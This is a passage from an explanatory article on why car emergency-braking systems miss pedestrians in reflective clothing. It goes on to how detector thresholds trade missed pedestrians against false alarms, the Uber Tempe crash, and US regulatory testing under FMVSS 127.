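The six cars are also a small sample. In dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, ADAC spokesman Fabian Faehrmann said that results from one car can't be transferred to another, but he suspected that other models with the same systems would have similar problems, especially those from the same manufacturing group.

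The child's outfit changed in two ways at once, which makes the cause harder to identify. The reflective clothing may have interfered with the detectors, or the school bag may have changed the child's outline. Earlier Canadian tests suggest that a bag alone can affect detection.

### The Canadian tests of clothes and bags

In *The ideal vulnerable road user*, Charlebois, Anctil and colleagues (2023) ran over 1,000 track tests for Transport Canada on 13 cars from model years 2019 to 2021. Each car went through only some of the tests. As ADAC did later, they found the highest speed at which a car reliably avoided a standard dummy, then repeated the run with the dummy in different clothing, though none of it was reflective.

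The colour of a jacket had no significant effect. Accessories that changed the body's outline mattered more, especially an umbrella for the adult dummy and a backpack for the child dummy. All five cars tested with an adult dummy that wore a hat and dark jacket and carried a bag and umbrella avoided fewer collisions than they did with the standard dummy. One car that had avoided the child dummy in standard clothes avoided it in only one of six runs when it wore a hat, a blue jacket and a backpack.

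The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they inferred when a car had detected the dummy from the time of its collision warning. An earlier warning did not always mean the car avoided a collision. One car warned earlier than usual when the adult dummy wore a hat and dark jacket and carried a bag, yet hit it in all five runs. The car may have detected the dummy and then lost it, or made the wrong braking decision. Two other cars avoided the dummy in every run with the same outfit.

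These findings mean that the reflectors may not be the only cause of the failures with ADAC's schoolchild. The findings don't explain the IIHS results, because thin strips on black clothes barely change the body's physical outline.

### Possible explanations

Every explanation for these failures is partly conjecture, since the testers saw only whether the cars warned and braked. ADAC suspects the software that classifies road users rather than the sensors. According to Auto.cz's Czech report on the test, *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí*, a car may therefore register an object ahead without recognising it as a pedestrian. Some of ADAC's six cars combined a camera with radar and others had only cameras, so neither arrangement can be the sole cause.

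The IIHS results fit this suspicion. Two of the three systems used radar as well as a camera, and thin strips should make little difference to a radar echo. But if the software brakes for a pedestrian only when the detector also finds one in the camera image, a radar echo won't make up for a low detector score.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips on black clothes may have looked like a "segmented form" instead of a complete person. At night, black cloth can blend into a dark background, leaving only separate bright lines visible. A jacket or vest forms one connected patch, and the Mazda and all of ADAC's cars handled at least one of these better than strips on the limbs. ADAC's results suggest that bright cloth under the strips doesn't reliably solve the problem, although ADAC used different clothes and cars from those in the IIHS study.

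This explanation is incomplete. The Mazda slowed for the black clothes without strips, so its detector could find enough of the body to respond, and adding strips doesn't hide any of the body. Either the strips made the rest of the body harder to record, or the detector gave a lower score to a body with bright lines across it, as it might to someone crossed by several shadow edges.

Reflective strips could make a pedestrian's body harder to record by exceeding the camera's dynamic range. Suppose a strip looks 1,000 times as bright to the camera as the black cloth around it, and the road behind looks twice as bright as the cloth. If the camera shortens its exposure until the strip fits within the usual 256 brightness levels, an image with the common brightness curve shows the cloth at level 11 and the road at level 15. Noise could easily hide that difference. A longer exposure keeps the cloth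 visible, but the strip reaches the maximum level, and its light can spill into neighbouring pixels and blur the pedestrian's outline.

Neither IIHS nor ADAC names overexposure as the cause, and some results count against it. Thin strips cover so few pixels that they should barely affect the whole image's exposure. A reflective jacket creates a much larger bright area, yet the Mazda slowed for the jacket and not for the strips. Road lighting should also have helped, because it brightens the cloth much more than the strips, but the Honda and Mazda still didn't slow at 20 lux. Overexposure could contribute in some cars, and would fit the Honda's failure with the jacket.

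Faehrmann told dpa-AFX that ADAC's experts suspect the failures come from reflective strips near the ground, such as those on work trousers or a child's clothes, but he called this a conjecture. It would explain why the cars stopped for an adult in a vest but not for one in full workwear. One possible reason is that detectors learn to give low scores to traffic cones, marker posts and other roadside objects, which also have reflectors near the ground. ADAC hasn't shown that this happens.

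Low strips can't explain every failure, because the Honda failed to slow for a jacket with nothing reflective below it. Workwear also has more strips than a vest, often around the arms as well as the legs, so the results fit just as well with the explanation that strips make the body look like separate pieces. A test could separate the two explanations by putting the same strips on only the arms in some runs and only the lower legs in others.

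In IIHS's standard test, the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey suggest that strict specifications for dummies may encourage carmakers to design their software too narrowly. This could happen without any attempt to cheat, because engineers who adjust a system until it stops reliably for the standard dummy may never notice that it fails to stop for someone dressed differently.

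The detectors seem more likely to fail because reflective workwear at night is too rare in their training images than because they were fitted only to the standard test dummy. A detector fitted only to that dummy should also have trouble with white clothes, but the Honda CR-V did better with white than with black on a lit crossing, which suggests that it can cope with some variety. Only carmakers have the data to check this explanation. Either way, a good rating doesn't guarantee that a car will detect people in other clothes, since the CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-highest rating, in IIHS's earlier night test.

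The Subaru and the Mercedes show that production cars can detect at least some people in reflective clothing. Why they did better is unclear. Subaru's system measures depth with a pair of cameras, which could help it detect an upright figure whatever the person is wearing, but Kidd and Spivey did not test this.

ADAC expects that a software update could fix many of the affected cars. The Mercedes result doesn't establish this, because the other cars' cameras and computers may not be able to do the same. Neither the IIHS summary nor the dpa-AFX report includes a reply from the carmakers. IIHS's president, David Harkey, called the problem a "worrisome blind spot" and said some carmakers need to adjust their systems.

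### Why pedestrians should still wear it

ADAC advises pedestrians, especially children, to keep wearing reflective clothing in the dark. It considers the benefit of being more visible to drivers much greater than the risk of a braking system failing. IIHS asks carmakers to change their systems and doesn't advise anyone to dress differently.

Some simple arithmetic supports this advice. AEB matters only when the driver doesn't react in time, so

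risk of a collision = chance that the driver fails × chance that AEB then fails

Suppose drivers fail to react in time to 10 of every 1,000 pedestrians in dark clothes, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents 30% of the resulting collisions, leaving 7. If reflective clothing reduces the drivers' failures to 2 but stops AEB from working, 2 collisions remain. With AEB this effective, pedestrians would be safer in reflective clothing, even without AEB, as long as the clothing prevented more than 30% of the drivers' failures.

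Crash data suggest that reflective clothing still does pedestrians more good than harm in the dark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but made no difference on unlit roads, so reflective clothing has almost no AEB benefit to cancel out there. Dagens PS also reports a Finnish review of 23 pedestrians without reflectors who died in darkness or twilight. Investigators judged that a reflector would probably have prevented nine of the deaths (39%). The sample is small and the estimate depends on the investigators' judgment, but the failures in the track tests are also unlikely to affect every car.

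The balance could shift as AEB improves. If a future system prevented 90% of collisions with people in dark clothes and none with people in reflective workwear, the workwear would have to prevent more than 90% of drivers' failures to make up for it. A self-driving car has no driver to benefit from the reflectors. Road workers and ambulance crews often can't avoid the problem by dressing differently, because their employers or the law require reflective clothing.

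## How does the threshold trade missed pedestrians against false alarms?

If a detector gives someone in reflective workwear a score of 0.30, the car can react to them at a confidence threshold of 0.25 but not at 0.5. The lower threshold also keeps more boxes mistakenly drawn on lamp posts and posters, so an engineer who wants fewer missed pedestrians has to accept more false alarms unless the detector improves.

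### Ten boxes and a curve

Suppose a detector produces ten boxes on ten images that contain five pedestrians in total. The table lists the boxes from highest to lowest score. Each row gives the error rates when the threshold equals that box's score, so the software accepts that box and every box above it.

| Score | What is in the box | Pedestrians missed | False alarms | Miss rate | FPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
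| 0.96 | Pedestrian | 4 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.90 | Reflection in a shop window | 4 | 1 | 80% | 0.1 |
| 0.85 | Pedestrian | 3 | 1 | 60% | 0.1 |
| 0.72 | Pedestrian | 2 | 1 | 40% | 0.1 |
| 0.55 | Lamp post | 2 | 2 | 40% | 0.2 |
| 0.41 | Clothes on a rail | 2 | 3 | 40% | 0.3 |
| 0.30 | Pedestrian in reflective workwear | 1 | 3 | 20% | 0.3 |
| 0.18 | Tree | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 0.09 | Litter bin | 1 | 5 | 20% | 0.5 |
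| 0.03 | Traffic light | 1 | 6 | 20% | 0.6 |

On a graph with FPPI on the horizontal axis and the miss rate on the vertical, these rows form a staircase. Each false alarm moves the line one step right, and each newly found pedestrian moves it one step down. The miss rate starts at 80%, drops to 40% at 0.1 false positives per image and to 20% at 0.3, and then stays flat. With thousands of boxes, the steps merge into a curve that is usually steep at strict thresholds and nearly flat at loose ones.

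This line never reaches zero because the fifth pedestrian has no usable box at any score. In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) ran YOLOv8s, a small general-purpose detector, on 6,000 labelled pedestrians from each of PIE and JAAD, two datasets filmed from moving cars. Even at a threshold of 0.001, the detector had no matching box for 27% of the PIE pedestrians and 21% of the JAAD pedestrians. Many of those missed were probably very small, since the sample included people 30 pixels tall and the detector worked on images shrunk to a third of their width.

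### What a miss costs

To choose a point on the curve, an engineer has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose a box contains a pedestrian with probability p, a miss costs c_FN and a false alarm costs c_FP. The expected costs are

accepting the box: (1 − p) × c_FP

rejecting the box: p × c_FN

Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN, which rearranges to

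p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the software should accept any box that is more likely right than wrong, which means a probability threshold of 0.5. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.1, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 0.01. At 0.01, the car reacts even to boxes that have a 99% chance of being wrong. This may be sensible if the car only slows down slightly, but emergency braking on a fast road has a much higher c_FP, so the software can accept a box for slowing down and reject the same box for emergency braking.

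Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, write the same rule with a single number λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. The limit is then 1/(1 + λ). Engineers commonly choose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines recall and precision. For the detector in that study, this was equivalent to setting λ to about 1.8. An engineer who tunes for F1 is therefore treating a missed object as less than twice as bad as a false alarm, perhaps without realising it. The F2 score, which gives recall more weight, corresponds to a λ of about 6.2.

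### When scores are not probabilities

The cost rule needs the probability p, but a detector outputs a score, which training does not make equal to p. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold at 0.01 because a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but only 1 in 2,000 boxes with that score contains a pedestrian. At that score, the car gets 1,999 false alarms for each extra pedestrian it finds, about 20 times the 99 that the rule accepts. If the scores are too low instead, the same threshold discards boxes containing pedestrians that the rule would keep.

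*Can We Trust You?* (2019) describes a detector for self-driving cars that was over-confident at scores below 0.7 and under-confident above that. Because of the over-confidence at low scores, a car with a low threshold would have more false alarms than planned.

Correcting all the scores with one formula may not be enough. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) reports that the error also depends on box properties such as position and size. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) argues that bias related to size worsens detection itself, because boxes of different sizes are ranked in the wrong order. *Beyond Classification* (2023) points out that what counts as a "correct" box is partly a convention, so p is the probability of a match under the chosen IoU limit, which can be lower than the probability that someone is there.

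A detector's scores also vary between datasets. Florez-Zela found that a third of the pedestrians YOLOv8s correctly detected scored below 0.284 on PIE and below 0.164 on JAAD. A threshold of 0.25 would therefore discard less than a third of the correct detections on PIE and more than a third on JAAD.

Taylor and colleagues tried to correct the scores of a larger detector, YOLOv8x, by training a second model to estimate the probability that a box is real from the detector's outputs. They trained it on 21,831 labelled images from BDD100K, a driving dataset. On other BDD100K images, its estimates were off by an average of only 0.11 percentage points. But on foggy images from another dataset, about 17% of the boxes with an estimated probability near 9% were real. Foggy images are not clean, but *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review, says that calibration often fails when images differ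 from the training data in other ways too.

Engineers can avoid probabilities by counting errors on labelled images and choosing the threshold with the lowest total cost:

total cost = λ × misses + false alarms

For the ten boxes in the table, the best threshold with λ = 1 is 0.72, which gives two misses and one false alarm. With λ = 10 it is 0.30, which gives one miss and three false alarms. The best threshold changes at λ = 2, and going below 0.30 never helps because the detector finds no more pedestrians. This method works with uncalibrated scores, but it gives the best threshold only for images like those in the sample, and choosing a threshold for real use requires far more than ten boxes.

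### From images to hours of driving

Benchmarks count false alarms per image, while a driver notices them per hour or per year. At 0.1 false positives per image and 20 images a second, a detector produces

0.1 × 20 × 3,600 = 7,200 false boxes an hour

Suppose a carmaker accepts one needless emergency stop in 1,000 hours of driving. The camera records 72 million images in that time, so the whole system can raise only about 1.4 false alarms per 100 million images. A rate of 0.1 per image is about 7 million times too high, and even 0.01 per image, the strictest point in the LAMR calculation, is 720,000 times too high.

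Part of this gap comes from counting boxes instead of events. A lamp post that the detector mistakes for a person for three seconds produces 60 false boxes but can cause only one needless stop. If every false object lasted that long, the 7,200 boxes would come from 120 objects an hour. If one in a hundred of these seemed to be in the car's path, 1.2 an hour would remain, which is still 1,200 times too many. Both assumptions are invented, but they show how many false alarms the rest of the system would still have to remove.

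Tracking removes false boxes that appear in only one or two images, but it isn't nearly enough on its own. The best result that Braun and colleagues cite, a 37% reduction, would leave about 4,500 of the 7,200 boxes. A path filter ignores objects that the car is not going to hit, which removes most posters and shop-window reflections if the estimated distances are right. Neither step reliably removes a false pedestrian that persists and is straight ahead, such as a life-size picture on the back of a van or, on a bend, a roadside post that stays straight ahead until the car turns.

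These filters can also cause misses. Someone standing on the kerb is outside the car's path until they step into the road, and by then the car may be too close to stop.

### Three images out of five

A simple tracking rule is to react only if the detector finds the same object in at least three of five consecutive images. If q is the chance of an error in one image and the errors are independent, the chance of at least three errors in five images is

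10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

If the detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, this rule lowers the miss rate to 0.9%. If the detector mistakes an object for a pedestrian in 1% of images, the rule lowers the false alarm rate to about 1 in 100,000. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both errors. The table compares this rule with looser and stricter ones, again assuming independent errors.

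| Images needed | Chance of missing the pedestrian | Chance of accepting the false object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 8% | 1 in 20 million |

The number of images needed acts as a second threshold, with its own trade between misses and false alarms.

These figures hold only if the errors are independent from one image to the next. If the detector either misses a person in all five images or finds them in all five, every row has a 10% miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100, so the rule doesn't help.

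Real errors are somewhere in between. Suppose the detector always misses the 5% of pedestrians who wear certain clothes, and misses everyone else in 5.3% of images, independently from one image to the next. The average miss rate per image is still 10%. But under the three-of-five rule, the car misses 5.1% of pedestrians, about six times as many as the independent calculation predicts. Nearly all of them are people in those clothes, because the rule can't correct an error that repeats in every image.

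Shadows and clothing cause mostly systematic errors on this time scale. A coat that blends into the road in one image will usually still do so a twentieth of a second later, and the shadow of a building barely moves. The shop-window reflection described earlier stayed visible for about 19 consecutive images. The failures in the IIHS tests look persistent too. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed in any run with reflective strips, although their cameras must have recorded many images on each approach. Only the carmakers could check the scores to confirm this.

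Waiting also uses up distance. Five images at 20 a second take 0.25 seconds, in which a car at 40 km/h travels 2.8 m. By the formula used for the ADAC test, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² and would otherwise have stopped just in time would hit the pedestrian at 24 km/h. The rule can act sooner if the first three images all contain a detection, but the delay is still 0.15 seconds, or 1.7 m.

### What LAMR hides

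Two detectors with different curves can have the same log-average miss rate. Suppose detector A misses 20% of pedestrians at all nine false-positive rates. Detector B misses 40% at the four strictest rates, 20% at the middle one and 10% at the four loosest. Both have a log-average miss rate of 20%, but B misses twice as many pedestrians as A at 0.01 false positives per image and half as many at 1 per image.

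Feifel and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real detectors they compared, whose curves were close together in the middle and furthest apart at the two ends. They also objected that LAMR treats a distant person on the pavement the same as someone directly in front of the car. They presented an alternative to LAMR at a 2022 workshop on AI safety in Vienna and posted it as a preprint in November 2025.

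Their method uses the labels of Cityscapes, the dataset behind CityPersons, which identify the person or object that each pixel belongs to. With these, they sorted 2,549 pedestrians into five groups:

- Foreground: 348 people who are clearly visible and at least 190 pixels tall. With the Cityscapes camera, this puts them within the 22 m that a car needs to stop from 30 km/h on a slippery road.
- Background: 1,269 people who are clearly visible but smaller.
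- Environmental occlusion: 364 people partly hidden by objects such as cars or signs, or cut off by the edge of the image.
- Crowd occlusion: 438 people partly hidden by other people.
- Ambiguous occlusion: 130 people hidden by both.

False alarms on or near real people can be split into scale errors, which are centred on the person, and localisation errors, which overlap the person with an IoU of at least 0.25. All other false alarms are called ghost detections.

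The researchers then calculated LAMR for foreground pedestrians only, and again with only ghost detections counting as false alarms. They did this for four detector designs, which differ mainly in the network that extracts features from the image. The table gives averages over eleven training runs of each design.

| Feature network | LAMR, "reasonable" subset | LAMR, foreground | LAMR, foreground, ghosts only |
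|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

BGC-HRNet-w32 did best on all three measures, but the order of the others changed. MDLA-UP-34 was second on the usual benchmark score and last at finding nearby people with few ghosts. FPN-ResNet-50 went from last to second, and its confidence interval overlaps that of BGC-HRNet-w32. Detectors that are good at finding small, distant people do better on the usual score because the background group is nearly four times as large as the foreground group.

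The foreground group still covers only some of the pedestrians in danger. It leaves out anyone partly hidden, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked car. It is also based on a driving speed of 30 km/h. At 60 km/h the stopping distance is 61 m, and an adult that far away is only about 70 pixels tall and counts as background.

### A threshold that misses nobody

Feifel and colleagues also propose setting the upper bound for the operating point at the highest threshold that keeps foreground misses to a minimum. They found this bound separately for each detector. They argue that if the miss rate at the bound is zero on a validation dataset, the detector is certain to find every foreground pedestrian, and lowering the threshold cannot cause a new foreground miss.

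Lowering the threshold can't make a detector miss more pedestrians, because the extra low-scoring boxes can't remove a box that has already matched someone. This argument covers only the detector. In a car, a tracker could still confuse a person's path with a false detection nearby.

The certainty applies only to the 348 people used to find the bound. If the detector found them all, the bound is the lowest of their 348 scores. A new pedestrian from similar streets is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of 349, so the chance of scoring below the bound is 1 in 349, or about 0.3%. This is an expected value, and if the 348 pedestrians are independent, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.86% at the 95% confidence level. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes an existing method that uses ranked scores in this way to keep the error rate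 below a chosen limit with high probability, a weaker guarantee than certainty but one that the data can support.

Seven of the 44 detectors each missed one of these 348 foreground pedestrians even at a threshold of 0.01, the lowest the researchers used.

Detectors also produce many false alarms at the bound. The lowest rate was 0.48 ghost detections per image, from one of the FPN-ResNet-50 detectors, or nearly 35,000 an hour at 20 images a second. LAMR provides little information about this operating point because seven of the nine false-positive rates used to calculate it are below 0.48. Those rates correspond to stricter thresholds, at which the detector would already have missed someone nearby.

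The idea is still useful as a test because it requires engineers to report how many ghost detections a detector produces when it finds everyone close to the car. This number had no clear relation to LAMR. The researchers leave open how far tracking could relax the requirement to find every such person in every image.

### Moving along the curve or improving it

Changing the threshold moves a detector along a fixed curve, reducing one error and increasing the other. In the example with ten boxes, raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.72 removes the lamp post and the clothes, but also the pedestrian in workwear. A better detector might reject the lamp post and the clothes but keep the pedestrian. It would then miss 20% of pedestrians at 0.1 false positives per image instead of 0.3, and its whole curve would be lower.

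If a method is said to "reduce false alarms", an engineer should check how the miss rate changed at the same number of false alarms. LAMR is useful here despite its faults, because raising the threshold alone doesn't change it.

*A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* describes a recent attempt to improve the curve. It is meant for detectors that work from proposed regions, such as Faster R-CNN, and has three parts:

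- During training, the usual overlap rule labels some regions as background even though they show a person's torso. A small extra network finds these regions and removes them, so the detector doesn't learn to reject parts of people.
- In use, the same small network discards proposed regions that don't look like a person.
- The detector also splits each region down the middle and keeps it only if the whole and both halves score high enough.

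The compact version leaves out the second part to save time. The table shows how each version changed the LAMR of Faster R-CNN and MetroNext, a much smaller detector, and how much processing time it added per image on a desktop graphics card.

| Detector and dataset | Original LAMR | Compact version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, CityPersons | 73.63% | −1.41 points, +4 ms | −1.87 points, +30 ms |
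| MetroNext, CityPersons | 71.87% | −2.60 points, +5 ms | −3.11 points, +23 ms |
| MetroNext, Caltech | 64.82% | −0.38 points, +4 ms | −0.61 points, +21 ms |

LAMR fell in every case, but the improvements are small. They also start from very high miss rates. By comparison, Hasan and colleagues got 16.4% from a Faster R-CNN on the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, so we can't tell much from these results about whether the method would help a strong detector on the same people. The smallest gains could be partly chance. In the experiments by Feifel and colleagues, eleven FPN-ResNet-50 runs differed only in their random starting values, and the best run had a LAMR 0.7 points below the average.

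Splitting regions down the middle is also risky for half-hidden pedestrians. If a parked van covers a pedestrian's left side, the left half of the region shows only the van and may score too low. The overall results suggest that such losses didn't outweigh the gains, but an average can't show whether half-hidden pedestrians did worse.

Extra processing also means the car travels farther between results. On a Jetson Nano, an entry-level computer for small devices, the full version raised MetroNext's processing time from 377 to 541 ms per image. At 541 ms, a car moving at 40 km/h would travel 6 m between results. A production car would have a faster computer, but a method that makes fewer errors per image can still leave the car less time to stop.

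### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal risk control is a procedure for choosing a threshold so that the miss rate stays within a set budget on average. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, adapted it to object detectors. It needs no knowledge of how the network works and no retraining. Applied to missed pedestrians, it has four steps:

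1. Choose a budget α, such as 10% of pedestrians.
2. Collect n labelled images that played no part in training.
3. For each possible threshold, calculate the share of pedestrians that the detector misses in each image, and add these shares up to get S.
4. Use the highest threshold for which (S + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than α.

The added 1 stands for the next image, on the pessimistic assumption that the detector will miss everyone in it. With 99 images and a budget of 10%, S can be at most 9, so the average miss rate on those images can be at most 9.1%. With 999 images, it can be up to 9.9%. A budget of 0.1% needs at least 999 images, and with only 999 the detector must find everyone in all of them.

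If the next image comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the expected share of pedestrians missed does not exceed the limit α. This is proven for any detector, even one with badly calibrated scores, provided that some threshold meets that limit.

The guarantee holds on average over images and over possible sets of labelled images, and Andéol and colleagues stress that it doesn't hold for every individual image. A detector could meet a 10% error limit and still miss everyone in reflective workwear, as long as they were rare enough. The guarantee also depends on how the user defines an error. The two main measures that Andéol and colleagues propose for setting the threshold compare only the number of boxes with the number of objects, so three boxes on lamp posts would count as no error in an image with three pedestrians.

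Taylor and colleagues required the boxes to match real objects. They used YOLOv8x without any training on driving images and counted vehicles and two-wheelers as well as people. They chose a threshold on clear daytime images from BDD100K, aiming to miss at most 20% of objects, and then ran the detector at night. It missed between 28% and 36%. The cause was that the night images came from a different source than the daytime ones, since the inputs were clean and nothing was wrong with the camera or the mathematics.

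Choosing a new threshold on night images brought misses back within the budget but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. At 20 images a second, that is at least 860 false alarms every second. These results are preliminary, and a detector trained for driving should do much better, but they illustrate that the procedure limits misses and lets false alarms rise as far as necessary. A stricter budget might have been impossible to meet, because 11% to 18% of objects had no matching box at any score.

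The result was different when Taylor and colleagues chose thresholds by total cost, using a fixed cost ratio instead of a fixed budget. Separate thresholds for each type of weather then brought almost no benefit, with a total cost 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. Missed pedestrians and false alarms both became more common in difficult conditions, but the threshold that best balanced them stayed nearly the same.

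Statisticians have studied how to extend the guarantee to new conditions. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a limit on how much the average error can increase, based on how different the new images are from the labelled ones. For an unforeseen condition, that difference is unknown. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes giving more weight to labelled images that resemble the new conditions. This requires more data when the weights are large, and it can't help if none of the labelled images are similar.

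Engineers can instead choose a separate threshold for each known condition, as Taylor and colleagues did for night. The car then has to detect the condition while driving. It can easily distinguish day from night, but the researchers couldn't reliably identify fog from camera images alone. A separate threshold for people in reflective workwear would be even harder to use, because the car usually can't detect what someone is wearing until it has found them.

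## How do carmakers and regulators settle that trade?

Carmakers choose the thresholds and braking rules for their own systems and rarely publish them. Regulators mostly judge the result by testing finished cars on a track and investigating when enough drivers complain. The right balance depends on whether anyone is driving.

### With and without a driver

Braun and colleagues, who worked at Daimler and Delft University of Technology, wrote in 2018 that detecting about 90% of people was acceptable in driver assistance systems, as long as the false alarm rate was "essentially zero". They expected self-driving cars to need much better detection.

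Suppose 1,000 pedestrians step in front of cars and the drivers brake in time for 990 of them. An emergency braking system that works for 90% of the other 10 leaves one collision. Without drivers, the same system leaves 100. To match the driver and the system together, a driverless car would have to stop for 999 of the 1,000. (The example assumes that the driver and the system fail independently. In practice both do worse in the dark, so the combination is less safe than this.)

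A false alarm also does more harm in driver assistance than in a driverless car. AEB brakes hard at the last moment, and neither the driver nor anyone following expects a sudden stop when the road ahead is clear. This justifies a high threshold. A driverless car controls its speed all the time, so it can slow down slightly for a doubtful object far ahead, which justifies a much lower threshold.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

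On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with an experimental self-driving system built by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lights. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The timeline below comes from the accident report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and from *Blind Spot*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

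| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | It changed its classification repeatedly, between vehicle, unknown object and bicyclist |
| 1.5 | She was partly in the car's lane. The system treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognised a moving bicycle on a collision course and began a one-second delay |
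| 0.2 | It alerted the operator that it was slowing down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

Uber had added the one-second delay to limit false alarms. When the system judged that a collision was imminent, it waited a second before braking so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over. According to *Blind Spot*, Uber's developers had also disabled emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically. NTSB adds that the system was designed not to use emergency braking when it could only make a crash less severe. In those cases, it relied on the operator.

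This rule greatly increased the impact speed. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 64 km/h (40 mph) and was about 21 m from Herzberg. If it had begun braking 0.2 seconds later, at 8 m/s², it would have hit her at about 22 km/h instead of 63 km/h (39 mph).

The sensors registered Herzberg when she was more than 100 m away, and the system tracked her until the crash. But it gave her several classifications, none of them pedestrian, and a pedestrian benchmark would have counted each one as a miss. It also failed to predict her path, because it reset its tracking history whenever the classification changed and so didn't recognise that she was moving into the car's lane.

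The last failures were in the decision software. The delay and the limit on emergency braking make sense as protection against false alarms only if someone else is ready to brake, so Uber had in effect chosen an operating point suited to driver assistance for a car that nobody was driving. Video showed the operator looking down from about 6 seconds before the crash until about 1 second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months earlier. The Volvo's own emergency braking couldn't help either, because it was designed to switch off while Uber's system was being tested.

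Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. At 45 mph (72 km/h), a car 4 seconds from impact can stop by braking at 2.5 m/s², less than a third as hard as in an emergency stop. But Uber's claim concerns one crash that its engineers already knew about, and it doesn't show how often the new software would have braked unnecessarily.

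### Braking for nothing

A car that brakes for no reason can cause a crash too, usually with the vehicle behind. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, after 354 complaints in nine months. That same month it opened another, covering about 1.7 million Hondas, after 278 complaints, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries.

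Complaints can't be converted into an error rate. The Tesla figure comes to fewer than one complaint per 1,000 cars, but most drivers never write to a regulator, and those who do may have experienced the fault many times. Some false alarms also have causes other than the detector. In 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars because a communication fault between two computer chips could trigger false collision warnings or emergency braking.

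Truck drivers report the same problem. In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road, according to *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* in the US trucking magazine Land Line. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. The investigation is still open more than three years later. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a truck that jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway and nearly hit the central reservation after a false activation.

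In comments to regulators, truckers said the shadows of overpasses and guardrails on bends triggered false braking. There is little other evidence that shadows cause false alarms in production vehicles, and these comments are weak evidence. A driver can see that the truck braked near a shadow, but not which sensor caused it to brake. Overpasses also reflect radar, so the radar could have triggered the braking.

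Regulators are also likely to hear about missed pedestrians more reliably than about false alarms, because a collision with a pedestrian leads to a police report. When a car brakes for nothing and nobody runs into it, the only record may be in the car's data, which the carmaker controls.

### What the US standard tests

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, covers cars and light trucks. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 after Congress ordered the agency to set minimum requirements. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires the system to brake for pedestrians at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h, and for vehicles ahead at up to 145 km/h.

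The track tests cover narrower ranges. Axios' *U.S. to require high-speed crash-avoidance tech on new cars* (2023) reports that when NHTSA proposed the rule, it wanted cars to avoid pedestrians at up to 37 mph (60 km/h), including at night. IIHS president David Harkey told Carrier Management (2024) that his institute had asked for tests in the dark because existing systems performed poorly at night.

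*FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, from the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems, lists three kinds of pedestrian test. An adult or child mannequin crosses from the left or right, stands in the car's path, or moves along it. In one version of the crossing test, an obstruction hides the mannequin at first. The car must warn the driver and then stop or slow down without touching the mannequin.

The conditions for these tests are strict:

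| Condition | What the standard allows |
|---|---|
| Daylight | At least 2,000 lux |
| Darkness | At most 0.2 lux, with low beams and high beams in separate tests |
| Low sun | No driving towards or away from the sun when it is below 15 degrees and within 25 degrees of the car's direction |
| Weather | No rain, fog or smoke |
| Road | Dry, evenly paved and nearly level |
| Surroundings | No other objects within 7.4 m of either side of the path, unless the test needs them |
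| Pedestrian | One adult and one child mannequin, each built to a fixed specification |

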